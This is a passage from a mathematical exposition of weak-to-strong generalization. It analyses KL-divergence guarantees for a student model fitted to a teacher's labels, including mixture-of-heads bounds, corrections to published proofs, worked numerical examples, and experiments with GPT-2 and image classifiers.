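$$\mathrm{KL}(g\Vert w)-\mathrm{KL}(g\Vert s)=\mathbb{E}_x\sum_i g_i\log\frac{s_i}{w_i}.$$

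The right side is minus the average of $\log(w_i/s_i)$ under the target. By Jensen's inequality, the average of $\log(w_i/s_i)$ is at most the logarithm of the average of $w_i/s_i$. The average of $w_i/s_i$ is at most 1, so its logarithm is at most zero. The gain is therefore at least zero, which means the student's test loss never exceeds the teacher's.

Both steps come from an older literature, which calls the minimizer of $\mathrm{KL}(w\Vert s)$ over $s$ in a convex set the "reverse information projection", even though *forward* KL training computes it. *Reverse Information Projections and Optimal E-statistics* (Lardy, Grünwald and Harremoës, 2023) restates a theorem of Li that contains the first inequality. Li considered a convex set of distributions, not necessarily closed, at finite KL divergence from a given distribution. He showed that all sequences in the set whose divergence tends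 to the infimum share one limit, and that the inequality holds for that limit against every member of the set. The theorem applies to classifiers if each model is treated as a distribution over input-label pairs, with the same input distribution for all models. The KL divergence between two models is then the average, over inputs, of the KL divergence between their label distributions.

The complete no-harm result also has a source. An appendix of *Multi-marginal Schrödinger Bridges with Iterative Reference Refinement* (2024) adapts a theorem of Csiszár and Shields, which states that

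$$\mathrm{KL}(q'\Vert p')+\mathrm{KL}(q'\Vert q)\ge\mathrm{KL}(q'\Vert p^*)$$

whenever $p^*$ minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(q\Vert p)$ over a convex set that contains $p'$. If $q$ is the teacher and both $q'$ and $p'$ are the target, the first term vanishes and the rest is the second row of the table. Nobody in that literature was thinking about teachers and students, but the result is the same.

Statisticians use Li's inequality for hypothesis tests that they interpret as bets, as in *Safe Testing* (2019). Suppose a gambler starts with one dollar and bets according to the teacher's probabilities $w$, at odds set by the student's probabilities $s$. If the label is $i$, the bet multiplies the gambler's money by $w_i/s_i$. By Li's inequality, if any member of the student's class generates the labels, the expected multiplier is at most one, so the gambler does not expect to make money. The target $g$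 is in this class, so the gambler's average rate of growth cannot be positive. That rate is $\mathrm{KL}(g\Vert s)-\mathrm{KL}(g\Vert w)$, the student's test loss minus the teacher's.

Since the logarithm is strictly concave, the gain is positive if the student disagrees with the teacher on any input. But the misfit does not determine the size of the gain, as the earlier example with a constant student shows (teacher at 0.9 and 0.6, forward student at 0.75, reverse student at 0.786).

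| Constant target | Gain after forward KL | Gain after reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.081 | 0.067 |
| 0.95 | 0.031 | 0.067 |

The reverse-trained student's gain equals its misfit, 0.067, for any constant target. The forward-trained student's misfit is 0.063 measured as $\mathrm{KL}(w\Vert s)$ and 0.071 measured as $\mathrm{KL}(s\Vert w)$, and if the target is 0.95, its gain is less than half of either. No fixed fraction of the misfit would work as a lower bound on the forward-trained student's gain. As the target approaches 1, the gain falls to about 4% of $\mathrm{KL}(w\Vert s)$ if the teacher predicts 0.999 and 0.9, and to about 0.4% if it predicts 0.9999 and 0.99.

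Forward training does better in the first row of this table, so although its guarantee is weaker without the misfit term, the student is not necessarily worse.

### Forward KL on a class convex in logits

A simplified version of the standard recipe trains a logistic head on a frozen representation, using cross-entropy on the teacher's soft labels. The class of such heads is convex in logits but not in probabilities, so neither of the earlier results applies. A guarantee still follows from duality, the rule that replacing both points with the generator's gradients at those points and swapping the arguments gives another Bregman divergence. Mulgund and Pabbaraju state this rule but do not apply it to a single logistic head.

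Write $z_f$ for the log-odds of a model $f$. For KL, duality gives the logistic cost, with $\psi^*$ as its generator:

$$\mathrm{KL}(w\Vert s)=D_{\psi^*}(z_s,z_w),\qquad \psi^*(z)=\log(1+e^z).$$

The student now stands in the first argument, and the set of available $z_s$ is convex. Forward KL training is thus a Bregman projection of the usual kind, carried out in log-odds. Applying the Pythagorean inequality there and translating each term back into probabilities gives the dual Pythagorean inequality:

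$$\mathrm{KL}(w\Vert g)\ge\mathrm{KL}(s\Vert g)+\mathrm{KL}(w\Vert s).$$

The reverse risk falls by at least the forward misfit.

One can check this without duality. The three-point identity for $w$, $s$ and $g$ reads

$$\mathrm{KL}(w\Vert g)=\mathrm{KL}(w\Vert s)+\mathrm{KL}(s\Vert g)+\mathbb{E}_x\big[(s-w)(z_g-z_s)\big].$$

The path $z_t=z_s+t(z_g-z_s)$ moves the student toward the target in a straight line in log-odds. The derivative of the training objective along this path at $t=0$ equals the last term of the identity, and it cannot be negative if the student is at a minimum. The same calculation works for several classes with a softmax head, summed over the classes. Xu and colleagues prove a bound of the same form without assuming convexity, but it holds on average over random teachers and has an error term.

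This also explains a difficulty that Yao and colleagues left open. They tried to prove the same inequality for forward KL on a class convex in probabilities by taking the small step in probabilities. That step gives information about the slope at the student, but the cross term they needed contains $\log g$, so it is not linear in the target's probabilities. They concluded that they might need an additional assumption about the remainder of a Taylor expansion. With convexity in logits, there is no remainder because the cross term is linear in $z_g$.

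Convexity of the student class in probabilities isn't enough to guarantee that the reverse risk falls by at least the forward misfit. Suppose that two inputs are equally likely, the target probabilities are 0.99 and 0.6, and the teacher predicts 0.9 and 0.48. The student can choose any point on the straight segment between the target and a prediction of 0.5 on both inputs. Forward KL training picks 0.892 and 0.580. The reverse risk falls from 0.0869 for the teacher to 0.0825 for the student, a drop of 0.0044, but the forward misfit is 0.0103.

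For a linear head with unrestricted weights, the dual inequality is an equality, as in the squared-loss case. The equality has a simple interpretation. For any model $f$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(f\Vert g)=-H(f)-f\,z_g-\log(1-g),$$

so the teacher's reverse risk minus the student's is the average of $H(s)-H(w)+(s-w)z_g$. At the minimum, the average of $(s-w)z_g$ is zero, since $z_g$ is itself a direction in which the head can move. Therefore

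$$\mathrm{KL}(w\Vert g)-\mathrm{KL}(s\Vert g)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[H(s)\big]-\mathbb{E}_x\big[H(w)\big]=\mathrm{KL}(w\Vert s).$$

The guaranteed improvement is how much less certain the student is than its teacher, on average. Lower certainty can be a real improvement if the teacher was overconfident, but it can also be a loss of information, and reverse risk does not distinguish the two in the way test loss does.

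### A two-input example

The smallest logistic head has a single weight $\theta$ and predicts $\sigma(\theta h)$, where the representation $h$ is one number. Input A has probability 0.1 and $h=5$, and input B has probability 0.9 and $h=1$. The target has $\theta=1$. The teacher predicts 0.5 on A, where the target predicts about 0.993, and matches the target exactly on B.

| Model | $\theta$ | Prediction on A | Prediction on B | Test loss | Reverse risk |
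|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1 | 0.993 | 0.731 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher | none | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.0653 | 0.1814 |
| Student, forward KL | 0.271 | 0.795 | 0.567 | 0.0716 | 0.1082 |
| Student, reverse KL | 0.837 | 0.985 | 0.698 | 0.0027 | 0.0028 |

The forward student solves

$$0.1\cdot5\,\big(\sigma(5\theta)-0.5\big)+0.9\,\big(\sigma(\theta)-\sigma(1)\big)=0.$$

The student cannot be uncertain on A without also being uncertain on B, so its fit is a compromise. This lowers the reverse risk by 0.0731, which equals both the forward misfit and the rise in average entropy (from 0.5933 to 0.6664), but raises the test loss by 0.0063. On A, the student is closer to the target than the teacher was, which reduces that input's contribution to the test loss from 0.0653 to 0.0199. On B, where the teacher's prediction was perfect, the student's error adds 0.0518.

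Reverse risk weighs the same changes differently because it heavily penalizes uncertain predictions where the target probability is close to 0 or 1. Predicting 0.5 on A gives a loss of $\mathrm{KL}(0.5\Vert0.993)=1.81$ under reverse risk, compared with $\mathrm{KL}(0.993\Vert0.5)=0.65$ under the test loss. The improvement on A therefore counts almost three times as much, and the damage on B counts about the same as before. The damage doesn't show up in accuracy either, because the forward student picks the likelier class on both inputs, while the teacher is at chance on A.

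The rise in test loss does not contradict the no-harm result for forward KL, which requires a class convex in probabilities.

### Reverse KL with a logistic head

The reverse student in the example is far better. The penalty $\mathrm{KL}(s\Vert0.5)$ is at most $\log 2$, so ignoring the teacher's prediction of 0.5 on A adds at most 0.069 to the student's average loss, and the student nearly does ignore it. It still violates the inequality in the first row, because its gain of 0.0626 is smaller than its misfit, $\mathrm{KL}(s\Vert w)$, of 0.0640.

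The shortfall comes from the curvature of the class. At the minimum, the derivative of the reverse objective is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[s(1-s)\,h\,(z_s-z_w)\big]=0.$$

Following the tangent of the logistic curve from the student to the target gives a predicted change in probability of $(1-\theta)s(1-s)h$. The cross term that decides whether gain exceeds misfit contains the actual change, $g-s$. On B the predicted change, 0.0343, is close to the actual change, 0.0332. On A the curve flattens as it nears 1, so the predicted change is 0.0120 but the actual change is only 0.0083. Using the actual change therefore shrinks A's positive contribution to the cross term more than B's negative contribution, and the total is $-0.0014$.

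That violation is small, but a violation can also be large. Suppose we swap the weights, so that A has probability 0.9 and B has 0.1, and the teacher is exact on A but overconfident on B, where it predicts 0.953 instead of 0.731. The teacher's test loss is 0.0273. Reverse KL training gives $\theta\approx2.997$, which reproduces the teacher's overconfidence on B almost exactly and raises the student's log-odds on A from 5 to 15. The student's test loss is 0.0814, three times the teacher's. Reverse KL barely penalizes the increase on A, where the divergence is only $-\log0.993=0.0067$ even if the student is completely certain. The test loss, however, grows without limit as the student's log-odds on A rise.

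Forward KL training on this teacher gives $\theta\approx1.19$ and a test loss of only 0.0024. So for a single logistic head, neither direction guarantees a lower test loss, and the better choice depends on the teacher's mistake. The teacher was underconfident in the first example and overconfident in the second.

The reverse objective can also be harder to minimize because, as Mulgund and Pabbaraju point out, it is not convex in the weights of a logistic head, while the forward objective is. But each of the reverse objectives above has only one minimum, so the failures don't come from training getting stuck.

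### When the two directions agree

The directions differ little when the student's predictions are close to the teacher's. Expanding either divergence around the teacher gives the same leading term,

$$\mathrm{KL}(w\Vert s)\approx\mathrm{KL}(s\Vert w)\approx\frac{(s-w)^2}{2\,w(1-w)},$$

which is a squared error with a weight that depends on the teacher's confidence. Close to the point where a curve touches its tangent, the gap between them depends only on the curvature, and the curvature is almost the same at both points. If $\Delta$ is the difference in log-odds between student and teacher, the first disagreement is of third order:

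$$\mathrm{KL}(s\Vert w)-\mathrm{KL}(w\Vert s)\approx\tfrac16\,w(1-w)(1-2w)\,\Delta^3.$$

For a teacher at 0.70 and a student at 0.72, the forward and reverse divergences are 0.000978 and 0.000965. The two divergences differed far more in the earlier example of 0.5 and 0.9.

A path straight in probabilities and one straight in log-odds also differ only by an amount that is second order in the distance between their endpoints. The cross term multiplies this deviation by the difference between student and teacher, so the effect is third order, while gains and misfits are second order. When teacher, student and target are close together, the first, third and fourth rows of the table therefore approach the same weighted version of the squared-loss theorem. Forward KL on a class convex in probabilities also approaches it, with a misfit term that its general guarantee lacks.

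The two-input example moves in this direction if the teacher predicts 0.98 on A instead of 0.5. The forward student then has $\theta\approx0.966$ and the reverse student has $\theta\approx0.979$. Their test losses are 0.00011 and 0.00004, both below the teacher's 0.00061. The reverse student's gain is within 1% of its misfit.

The expansion requires the student's and teacher's probabilities to be close relative to their distance from 0 and 1. In the example with the overconfident teacher, the reverse student's misfit is only 0.0060, and its probability on A differs from the teacher's by less than 0.007. But the teacher's probability is also 0.007 from 1, so the expansion fails, and $\mathrm{KL}(w\Vert s)$ on A is nine times $\mathrm{KL}(s\Vert w)$. A small reverse misfit therefore doesn't show that the choice of direction was harmless.

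### Targets of 0 or 1

The guarantee for forward KL with a logistic head concerns the reverse risk, which contains the term $(1-s)\log\frac{1-s}{1-g}$. If the target $g$ is exactly 1, this term divides by zero, and the reverse risk is infinite for every model that predicts $s<1$. The teacher and the student then both have infinite reverse risk, so the inequality gives no information. The test loss, $\mathrm{KL}(1\Vert s)=-\log s$, is still finite. Realizability also fails, because a logistic head with finite weights cannot output exactly 1. A target of 0 or 1 is the natural choice for the many benchmark questions that have one correct answer.

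Replacing a target of 1 with a number slightly below 1 makes the reverse risk finite but arbitrary, because its value depends on the number chosen. For a model that predicts 0.9, the reverse risk is 0.14 if the target is 0.99 and 0.60 if it is 0.9999. The test loss is 0.071 in the first case and 0.105 in the second. As the target approaches 1, the test loss stays near 0.105, while the reverse risk grows without bound.

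Hard labels from the teacher are less of a problem for this guarantee. If the teacher answers 1, its reverse risk is $-\log g$, which is finite. The dual inequality still holds as long as the training loss attains its minimum.

Even when the target is a genuine probability, reverse risk is difficult to measure. Cross-entropy test loss is linear in $g$, so it can be estimated from labeled examples by averaging $-\log s$ at the observed label. Reverse risk contains $\log g$, which cannot be determined from a single yes-or-no label per input. Confirming the decrease in reverse risk that the dual inequality guarantees would therefore require the true probability for each input or many independent labels per input.

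## Mixtures of classifier heads, unreachable targets and finite data

The exact inequality for reverse KL training needs a student class that is convex in probabilities, a target inside that class, and training on the whole input distribution. An ordinary classifier head trained on a real dataset meets none of these conditions. Mulgund and Pabbaraju drop only convexity, while Yao and colleagues keep convexity but drop the other two. Both results keep the inequality but add error terms, and it matters how large these terms are compared with the gains that people hope to measure.

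### Averaging several heads

With reverse KL training, a single logistic head can violate the exact inequality because averages of logistic heads fall outside the class. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore replace the class with its convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of its heads' predicted probabilities. The hull is convex and still contains the target, so Corollary 4.2 applies to it directly.

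The difficulty is computational. If the data distribution has $N$ distinct inputs, Carathéodory's theorem shows that $N+1$ heads are enough to represent any two-class average in the hull, but $N$ may be in the millions. So Mulgund and Pabbaraju fix a number of heads $k$ and train a student of the form

$$s(x)=\sum_{a=1}^{k}\lambda_a\,\sigma\big(\theta_a\cdot h_s(x)\big),\qquad \lambda_a\ge 0,\quad \sum_a\lambda_a=1.$$

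Training adjusts the $k$ weight vectors $\theta_a$ and the mixing weights $\lambda_a$ together to minimize $\mathrm{KL}(s\Vert w)$. The set of $k$-head students is still not convex, since the average of two 100-head mixtures can need 200 heads, but it gets closer to the convex hull as $k$ grows.

Averaging also changes which students are available, and this matters as much as the proof does. Go back to the two inputs A and B with representations 5 and 1, where the target has weight 1, and let a head have any weight between −3 and 3. In one version the teacher is undecided on A and exact on B. In the other version the input frequencies are swapped, and the teacher is exact on A and overconfident on B. Here is what reverse KL training does with one head and with a mixture of two, which is all the hull requires in this example:

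| Teacher's mistake | Teacher's test loss | One head's test loss | Mixture's test loss | Mixture's gain | Mixture's misfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided on A | 0.0653 | 0.0027 | 0.0453 | 0.0200 | 0.0034 |
| Overconfident on B | 0.0273 | 0.0814 | 0.0254 | 0.0019 | 0.00002 |

The inequality holds for the mixture with both teachers. With the overconfident teacher, the mixture avoids the harm that a single head does. With the undecided teacher, it loses most of the improvement that a single head achieves by barely fitting the teacher's mistake. In that case the mixture puts 58% of its weight on a head with $\theta=3$ and 42% on one with $\theta\approx-0.48$, and it predicts 0.617 on A and 0.714 on B, fairly close to the teacher's 0.5 and 0.731. So the guarantee holds for the richer class partly because the student can match the teacher more closely.

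### Theorem 4.3

For each class $i$, let $\rho_i$ be the average over inputs of the largest value of $1/f_i(x)$ that any allowed head $f$ produces. It is finite if no head can push a probability too close to zero, which a limit on the heads' weights usually ensures. Theorem 4.3 of Mulgund and Pabbaraju, together with its multiclass version A.2, assumes that every $\rho_i$ is finite and that a single allowed head equals the target. (The proof needs only a target inside the hull.) Then for every $k$ there is a $\delta>0$ such that any $k$-head mixture whose training objective lies within $\delta$ of the lowest achievable value satisfies

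$$\mathrm{CE}(g,s)\le\mathrm{CE}(g,w)-\mathrm{KL}(s\Vert w)+O\big(\sqrt{c/k}\big),$$

where $c$ is the number of classes. The abstract that Mulgund and Pabbaraju published with the ICML version in July 2025 makes the same claim as the February preprint, that the error term vanishes as $k$ gets large.

### How the proof works

As in the proof of Theorem 4.1, the exact inequality holds for an ideal student $\bar s$, which here is the projection of the teacher onto the closed hull. The new step is to bound the error from replacing $\bar s$ with the trained mixture $s$, in both the misfit and the test loss.

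For the misfit, Mulgund and Pabbaraju adapt a sampling argument that Assaf Zeevi and Ronny Meir used in 1997 for density estimation. The ideal student is an average of possibly very many heads (or a limit of such averages). They treat its mixing weights as probabilities, draw $k$ heads independently at random, and take their equally weighted average, $Z$. At every input, $Z$ has mean $\bar s$ and variance at most $1/(4k)$, because a random number between 0 and 1 has variance at most 1/4 and averaging $k$ independent draws divides the variance by $k$.

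Now compare $\mathrm{KL}(Z\Vert w)$ with $\mathrm{KL}(\bar s\Vert w)$. The terms that contain the teacher are linear in the student's probabilities, so they are the same on average and drop out. Only the generator of KL, the negative entropy $\psi$, is left:

$$\mathbb{E}_Z\big[\mathrm{KL}(Z\Vert w)\big]-\mathrm{KL}(\bar s\Vert w)=\mathbb{E}_Z\big[\psi(Z)\big]-\psi(\bar s).$$

This difference is the Jensen approximation gap: how much a convex function rises on average when its argument fluctuates around a mean. It is at most half the curvature times the variance. The curvature of $p_i\log p_i$ is $1/p_i$, which $\rho_i$ controls, so after averaging over inputs the gap is at most

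$$\frac{1}{8k}\sum_{i=1}^{c}\rho_i.$$

Some draw of $k$ heads does at least as well as the average draw, so there is a $k$-head mixture whose misfit exceeds the ideal one by at most this amount. The best $k$-head mixture is at least as close. The sampling is needed only for the proof.

As before, the Pythagorean inequality with $s$ in place of the target shows that the two students are close:

$$\mathrm{KL}(s\Vert\bar s)\le\mathrm{KL}(s\Vert w)-\mathrm{KL}(\bar s\Vert w)\le\frac{1}{8k}\sum_i\rho_i+\delta.$$

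Up to this point every error is of order $1/k$. The square root comes in with the test loss. Replacing $\bar s$ by $s$ there changes it by

$$\mathrm{KL}(g\Vert s)-\mathrm{KL}(g\Vert\bar s)=\mathbb{E}_x\sum_i g_i\log\frac{\bar s_i}{s_i},$$

which is at most the largest difference between the two students' log-probabilities, averaged over inputs. To bound it, Mulgund and Pabbaraju use two facts. The logarithm has slope $1/p$, so the difference in logarithms is at most the difference in probabilities divided by the smaller probability. And Pinsker's inequality bounds the difference in probabilities by $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. KL behaves like a squared distance, so a KL of order $1/k$ allows the probabilities to differ by order $1/\sqrt k$. Writing $\rho$ for the largest $\rho_i$, the total error is

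$$\frac{1}{8k}\sum_i\rho_i+\rho^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{c}{4k}}.$$

### How large the error term is

With two classes, $k=100$ heads, as in most of the experiments, and $\rho=10$, which holds if every head keeps its probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, the Jensen gap contributes 0.025 nats (the unit of loss for natural logarithms). The logarithm bound contributes $10^{3/2}\sqrt{2/400}\approx2.24$ nats. The sum is 2.26 nats, whereas a model that always answers 0.5 has a cross-entropy of only 0.69 nats.

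With these numbers, every student satisfies the theorem's inequality. The target is one of the allowed heads, so a fully trained student's misfit cannot exceed the teacher's test loss, $\mathrm{KL}(g\Vert w)$. The theorem's upper limit on the student's test loss is therefore never below 2.26. But if all probabilities lie between 0.1 and 0.9, no student can have a test loss above $\mathrm{KL}(0.9\Vert0.1)\approx1.76$. Setting $\rho=10$ already favors the theorem, since classifiers often give an answer a probability of 0.99 or more. If heads may give probabilities as low as 0.01, the error term is about 71 nats.

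Mulgund and Pabbaraju suspected that the logarithm bound was too weak. From numerical calculations with two classes, they conjectured that the smaller probability belongs under the square root:

$$|\log p_i-\log q_i|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathrm{KL}(p\Vert q)}{\min(p_i,q_i)}}.$$

This would replace $\rho^{3/2}/2$ with $\rho/2$ in the constant, and they left the proof to future work. A short proof does exist, for any number of classes. Since $\log x\ge1-1/x$, the classes other than $i$ contribute at least $q_i-p_i$ to the divergence, so

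$$\mathrm{KL}(p\Vert q)\ge p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}-p_i+q_i.$$

Let $u$ be the absolute difference between $\log p_i$ and $\log q_i$. If $q_i$ is the larger probability, the right side is $p_i(e^u-1-u)$, which is at least $p_iu^2/2$. If $p_i$ is the larger, it is $q_i(1+(u-1)e^u)$, which is at least $q_iu^2/2$. Solving for $u$ gives the conjectured bound. In the two-class example with $\rho=10$, the error term becomes:

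| Heads $k$ | Published constant | Conjectured constant |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.26 | 0.73 |
| 10,000 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 0.007 |

At 100 heads, the improved term exceeds the loss of a coin-flipping model. It takes around 20,000 heads to fall below 0.05 nats, compared with 200,000 with the published constant.

The published proof also has a small gap. Its last step treats $\rho$ as a bound on the reciprocal probability at every input, but $\rho$ only bounds the average, and some inputs may have much larger values. If the bound does hold at every input, as in the example, the step is valid. If it holds only on average, the sharper logarithm bound closes the gap, because it lets the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality separate the reciprocal probability from the divergence. The logarithm term then becomes $\sum_i\rho_i/(2\sqrt k)$, which is 1.0 instead of 0.71 in the example, and the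 rate in $k$ stays the same.

The notation $O(\sqrt{c/k})$ understates the error when there are many classes, because it treats $\rho$ as a constant. The $c$ probabilities of a prediction add up to one, so their reciprocals average at least $c$, and hence $\rho\ge c$. The published error term is therefore at least $c^2/(2\sqrt k)$. For 100 classes and 100 heads this is 500 nats, whereas a uniform guess among 100 classes has a cross-entropy of only 4.6 nats.

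Mulgund and Pabbaraju leave open whether the square root in $k$ is necessary. A randomly drawn mixture $Z$ does better than the theorem's rate. Its probabilities differ from the ideal student's by order $1/\sqrt k$, but the differences go in both directions and cancel to first order in the test loss, so the expected error is of order $1/k$ (at most 0.15 nats in the example with 100 heads). Training instead picks the mixture closest to the teacher, and the proof doesn't rule out that this mixture's remaining deviation from the ideal student points away from the target.

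### Targets outside the class

Theorem 3 of Yao and colleagues keeps the convex class and lets the target lie outside it. Let $b$ be the best available student, the one that training on the true labels would produce, and let $\varepsilon=\mathrm{KL}(g\Vert b)$ be its test loss. Let $\hat s$ be the student that minimizes reverse KL on $n$ random inputs. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is now a chance of failure and no longer a training tolerance,

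$$\mathrm{KL}(g\Vert\hat s)\le\mathrm{KL}(g\Vert w)-\mathrm{KL}(\hat s\Vert w)+O(\sqrt{\varepsilon})+O\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{C}{n}}\Big)+O\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\Big).$$

The constant $C$ measures the complexity of the student class. The theorem also requires every probability to be at least some $\gamma>0$.

The $\sqrt\varepsilon$ term arises even without a finite sample, when $s$ is the exact minimizer over the whole distribution. The best student $b$ belongs to the class, so the exact inequality holds with $b$ in place of the target. Yao and colleagues then replace $b$ with the target in both the student's loss and the teacher's. Each replacement leaves a remainder, which they bound by $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}/\gamma$. In their experiments $\gamma$ is $10^{-3}$, so if $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the two bounds add up to about 283 nats.

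The bound is this loose mostly because it treats the remainders separately. Subtracting one from the other cancels the best student inside the logarithm, which leaves

$$\mathrm{KL}(g\Vert s)\le\mathrm{KL}(g\Vert w)-\mathrm{KL}(s\Vert w)+\mathbb{E}_x\sum_i(g_i-b_i)\log\frac{w_i}{s_i}.$$

Pinsker's inequality bounds the sum of the differences $|g_i-b_i|$ by $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ on average, and the logarithm is at most $\log(1/\gamma)$, about 6.9. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the error is at most 0.98 nats instead of 283. If the teacher's and student's log-probabilities never differ by more than 0.5, the error is at most 0.07 nats.

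This form also shows when an unreachable target hurts the student. The error term is positive if the teacher gives more probability than the student to the same answers that the best student underrates, which means the teacher is right about something that the student's class cannot express. Take the constant student again, with a teacher that predicts 0.9 and 0.6 on two equally likely inputs, and suppose that the target is 0.9 and 0.5. The teacher's test loss is only 0.010. Reverse KL training gives the constant 0.786, whose test loss is 0.122. If the exact inequality held, the student would improve on the teacher by at least the misfit, 0.067, but it is worse by 0.112. The best constant is 0.7, which gives an error term of 0.179, the difference between 0.067 and −0.112.

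Swapping the two target values changes the sign of the error term. If the targets are 0.5 and 0.9, the teacher has the difference between the inputs backwards, the error term is −0.179, and the gain is 0.247, more than three times the misfit. An unreachable target can therefore make the gain larger or smaller than the misfit, and $O(\sqrt\varepsilon)$ describes the worst case.

For benchmarks with a single correct answer, $\varepsilon$ is rarely small, because the target has zero entropy and $\varepsilon$ is the entire test cross-entropy of the best student. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.3 nats, which would be respectable for a hard yes-or-no dataset, then $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ is 0.77, and with $\gamma=10^{-3}$ the error could be as large as 5.4.

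### Finite data

The terms with $n$ arise because the student is trained on a finite sample of teacher-labeled inputs rather than the full distribution. Yao and colleagues use uniform convergence, the standard result that for a class of limited complexity, the average loss on $n$ random inputs is close to the true average loss for all members of the class at once, with a gap that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. So the student with the lowest misfit on the sample has a true misfit within order $1/\sqrt n$ of the lowest possible. The Pythagorean inequality then implies, as it did for mixtures, that $\mathrm{KL}(\hat s\Vert s)$ is also of order $1/\sqrt n$.

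The remaining term is the change in test loss when $\hat s$ replaces $s$. Yao and colleagues claim that this is also of order $1/\sqrt n$, but their argument has a mistake. They show that a weighted sum of $\log(s_i/\hat s_i)$ is small and conclude that the same sum with other weights must be small. This does not follow because the logarithms have both signs, so they may cancel under one set of weights and not under another.

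The argument used for mixtures does prove a weaker bound. A divergence of order $1/\sqrt n$ allows log-probabilities to differ by its square root, or order $n^{-1/4}$. For the 4,000 teacher-labeled examples that Yao and colleagues used in their experiments, $1/\sqrt n$ is 0.016 and $n^{-1/4}$ is 0.126, before multiplying by constants. The stated rate of $1/\sqrt n$ may still be correct. Reverse KL is strongly convex in the student's predictions and the class is convex, and under such conditions the excess training loss often shrinks like $1/n$, whose square root is the stated rate. Proving this would take a different argument from theirs.

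Neither theorem covers the usual situation, in which a logistic head learns from a finite sample and cannot reach the target. The errors from these two sources should add, but nobody has published the combined bound. Either error term alone can exceed any plausible gain, so the evidence for this case comes mostly from experiments.

### Synthetic tasks

Mulgund and Pabbaraju first tested the relation where they could control the target. They drew eight-dimensional Gaussian inputs and used a randomly initialized network with five hidden layers as the true representation. Each task was a random softmax classifier on top of that representation, with 2, 10, 50 or 100 classes. The teacher was a two-layer network and the student an eight-layer one. Each learned its representation from 10 such tasks, with 2,000 examples per task.

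Then, for each of 100 new tasks, the teacher fitted its head to 2,000 examples with true labels and labeled 2,000 fresh inputs. The student fitted a mixture of 100 heads to those labels by minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(s\Vert w)$. The two test losses and the misfit were estimated on another 2,000 inputs.

Gain and misfit were nearly equal for every number of classes, with more scatter at 100. The theorem does not predict such a close match, since for a convex hull the gain may be several times the misfit, as with the undecided teacher above. The theorem also does not formally apply here, because nothing in the setup limits the heads' weights, and without a limit $\rho$ is infinite. The match may be close because gradient descent left the 100 heads similar to each other, so that the mixture behaved almost like a single head close to its teacher, where every version of the inequality approaches the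 squared-loss one. Mulgund and Pabbaraju did not examine this possibility.

### Text and images

For real text, they used four datasets from the code OpenAI released with the original weak-to-strong paper: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), SciQ (science exam questions), CosmosQA (reading comprehension that needs common sense) and Amazon Polarity (positive or negative product reviews). They left out the fifth, a dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies, because no model seemed to beat random guessing on it in OpenAI's results.

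The teacher was the smallest GPT-2, and the students were GPT-2 medium, large and XL. The teacher's head was trained on half of the training data with true labels. The teacher then labeled the other half for the students, which again used a mixture of 100 heads trained with reverse KL. A penalty on large weights, with coefficient 0.1, brought the setup closer to the theorem's requirement of finite $\rho$. Mulgund and Pabbaraju repeated each run from 10 random starting points and reported averages.

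Every student had a lower test loss than its teacher on all four datasets. As the student grew from medium to XL, its misfit rose and its test loss fell. Accuracy never fell with student size except on BoolQ. The accuracies were lower than those of Burns and colleagues, and the paper gives two reasons. Only the heads were trained, and the non-convex reverse objective may have stopped training short of the minimum. Stopping short would also matter for the theorem, which covers only students within $\delta$ of the lowest achievable objective.

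The image experiments followed the same plan. The teacher was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the students were heads on two more modern networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/8, trained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels. On both CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and ImageNet (1,000 classes), the student with the larger misfit had the lower test loss and the higher accuracy. ViT-B/8 on ImageNet also did better than the 64.2% that Burns and colleagues reported for the same pair of models. But the direction of KL differed from the earlier experiment, and so did the number of heads (100 instead of one), so the result does not show which change helped.

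A trend across two or three students per dataset is modest evidence. Larger students have better representations, which could by themselves lower the test loss and make the teacher's errors harder to copy. The theory predicts this trend, but the trend does not test the inequality, which concerns the size of the gain relative to the misfit.

### Why misfit exceeded gain

On the real datasets, the misfit was consistently larger than the gain, although the theory's exact inequality requires it to be no larger. Mulgund and Pabbaraju looked into two possible causes, too few heads and an unreachable target.

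To examine the effect of the number of heads, they trained the largest student for each dataset with $k$ equal to 1, 10, 50 and 100. On every dataset except ImageNet, the difference between misfit and gain shrank as $k$ rose, which agrees with the theorem, and then leveled off. An error due to $k$ should keep shrinking toward zero, so the leveling off suggests that most of the difference remaining at 100 heads had another cause.

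To check whether the target was reachable, they trained the students on true labels and still found a substantial test loss, so no available student matched the target. They then measured the teacher's and student's losses against the best student's predictions instead of the true labels, which makes the target reachable by definition. With this change, and with all datasets pooled, gain and misfit agreed much better, and the plot resembled those from the synthetic tasks.

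This worked because putting $b$ in place of $g$ makes $g_i-b_i$ zero in the formula for the exact error, so the error term disappears whatever the teacher and student predict. The original excess of misfit over gain then means that the teachers were, on balance, right about some things the students' heads could not express.

The substitution also changes the meaning of "gain", which now measures how much closer the student comes to the best student, not to the true labels that matter to someone who wants correct answers. Finding the best student also requires true labels, so a supervisor without them could measure only the misfit, which overstated the improvement every time on these datasets.

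### ImageNet

ImageNet followed the general trend in misfit and test loss, but the difference between misfit and gain did not shrink consistently as $k$ rose. ImageNet's values were so far outside the range of the others that Mulgund and Pabbaraju left it out of the combined plot of the other datasets. They suspect its 1,000 classes are the cause, since $\sqrt{c/k}$ is still above 3 when $k=100$ and the class count may dominate the error term for every $k$ they tried.

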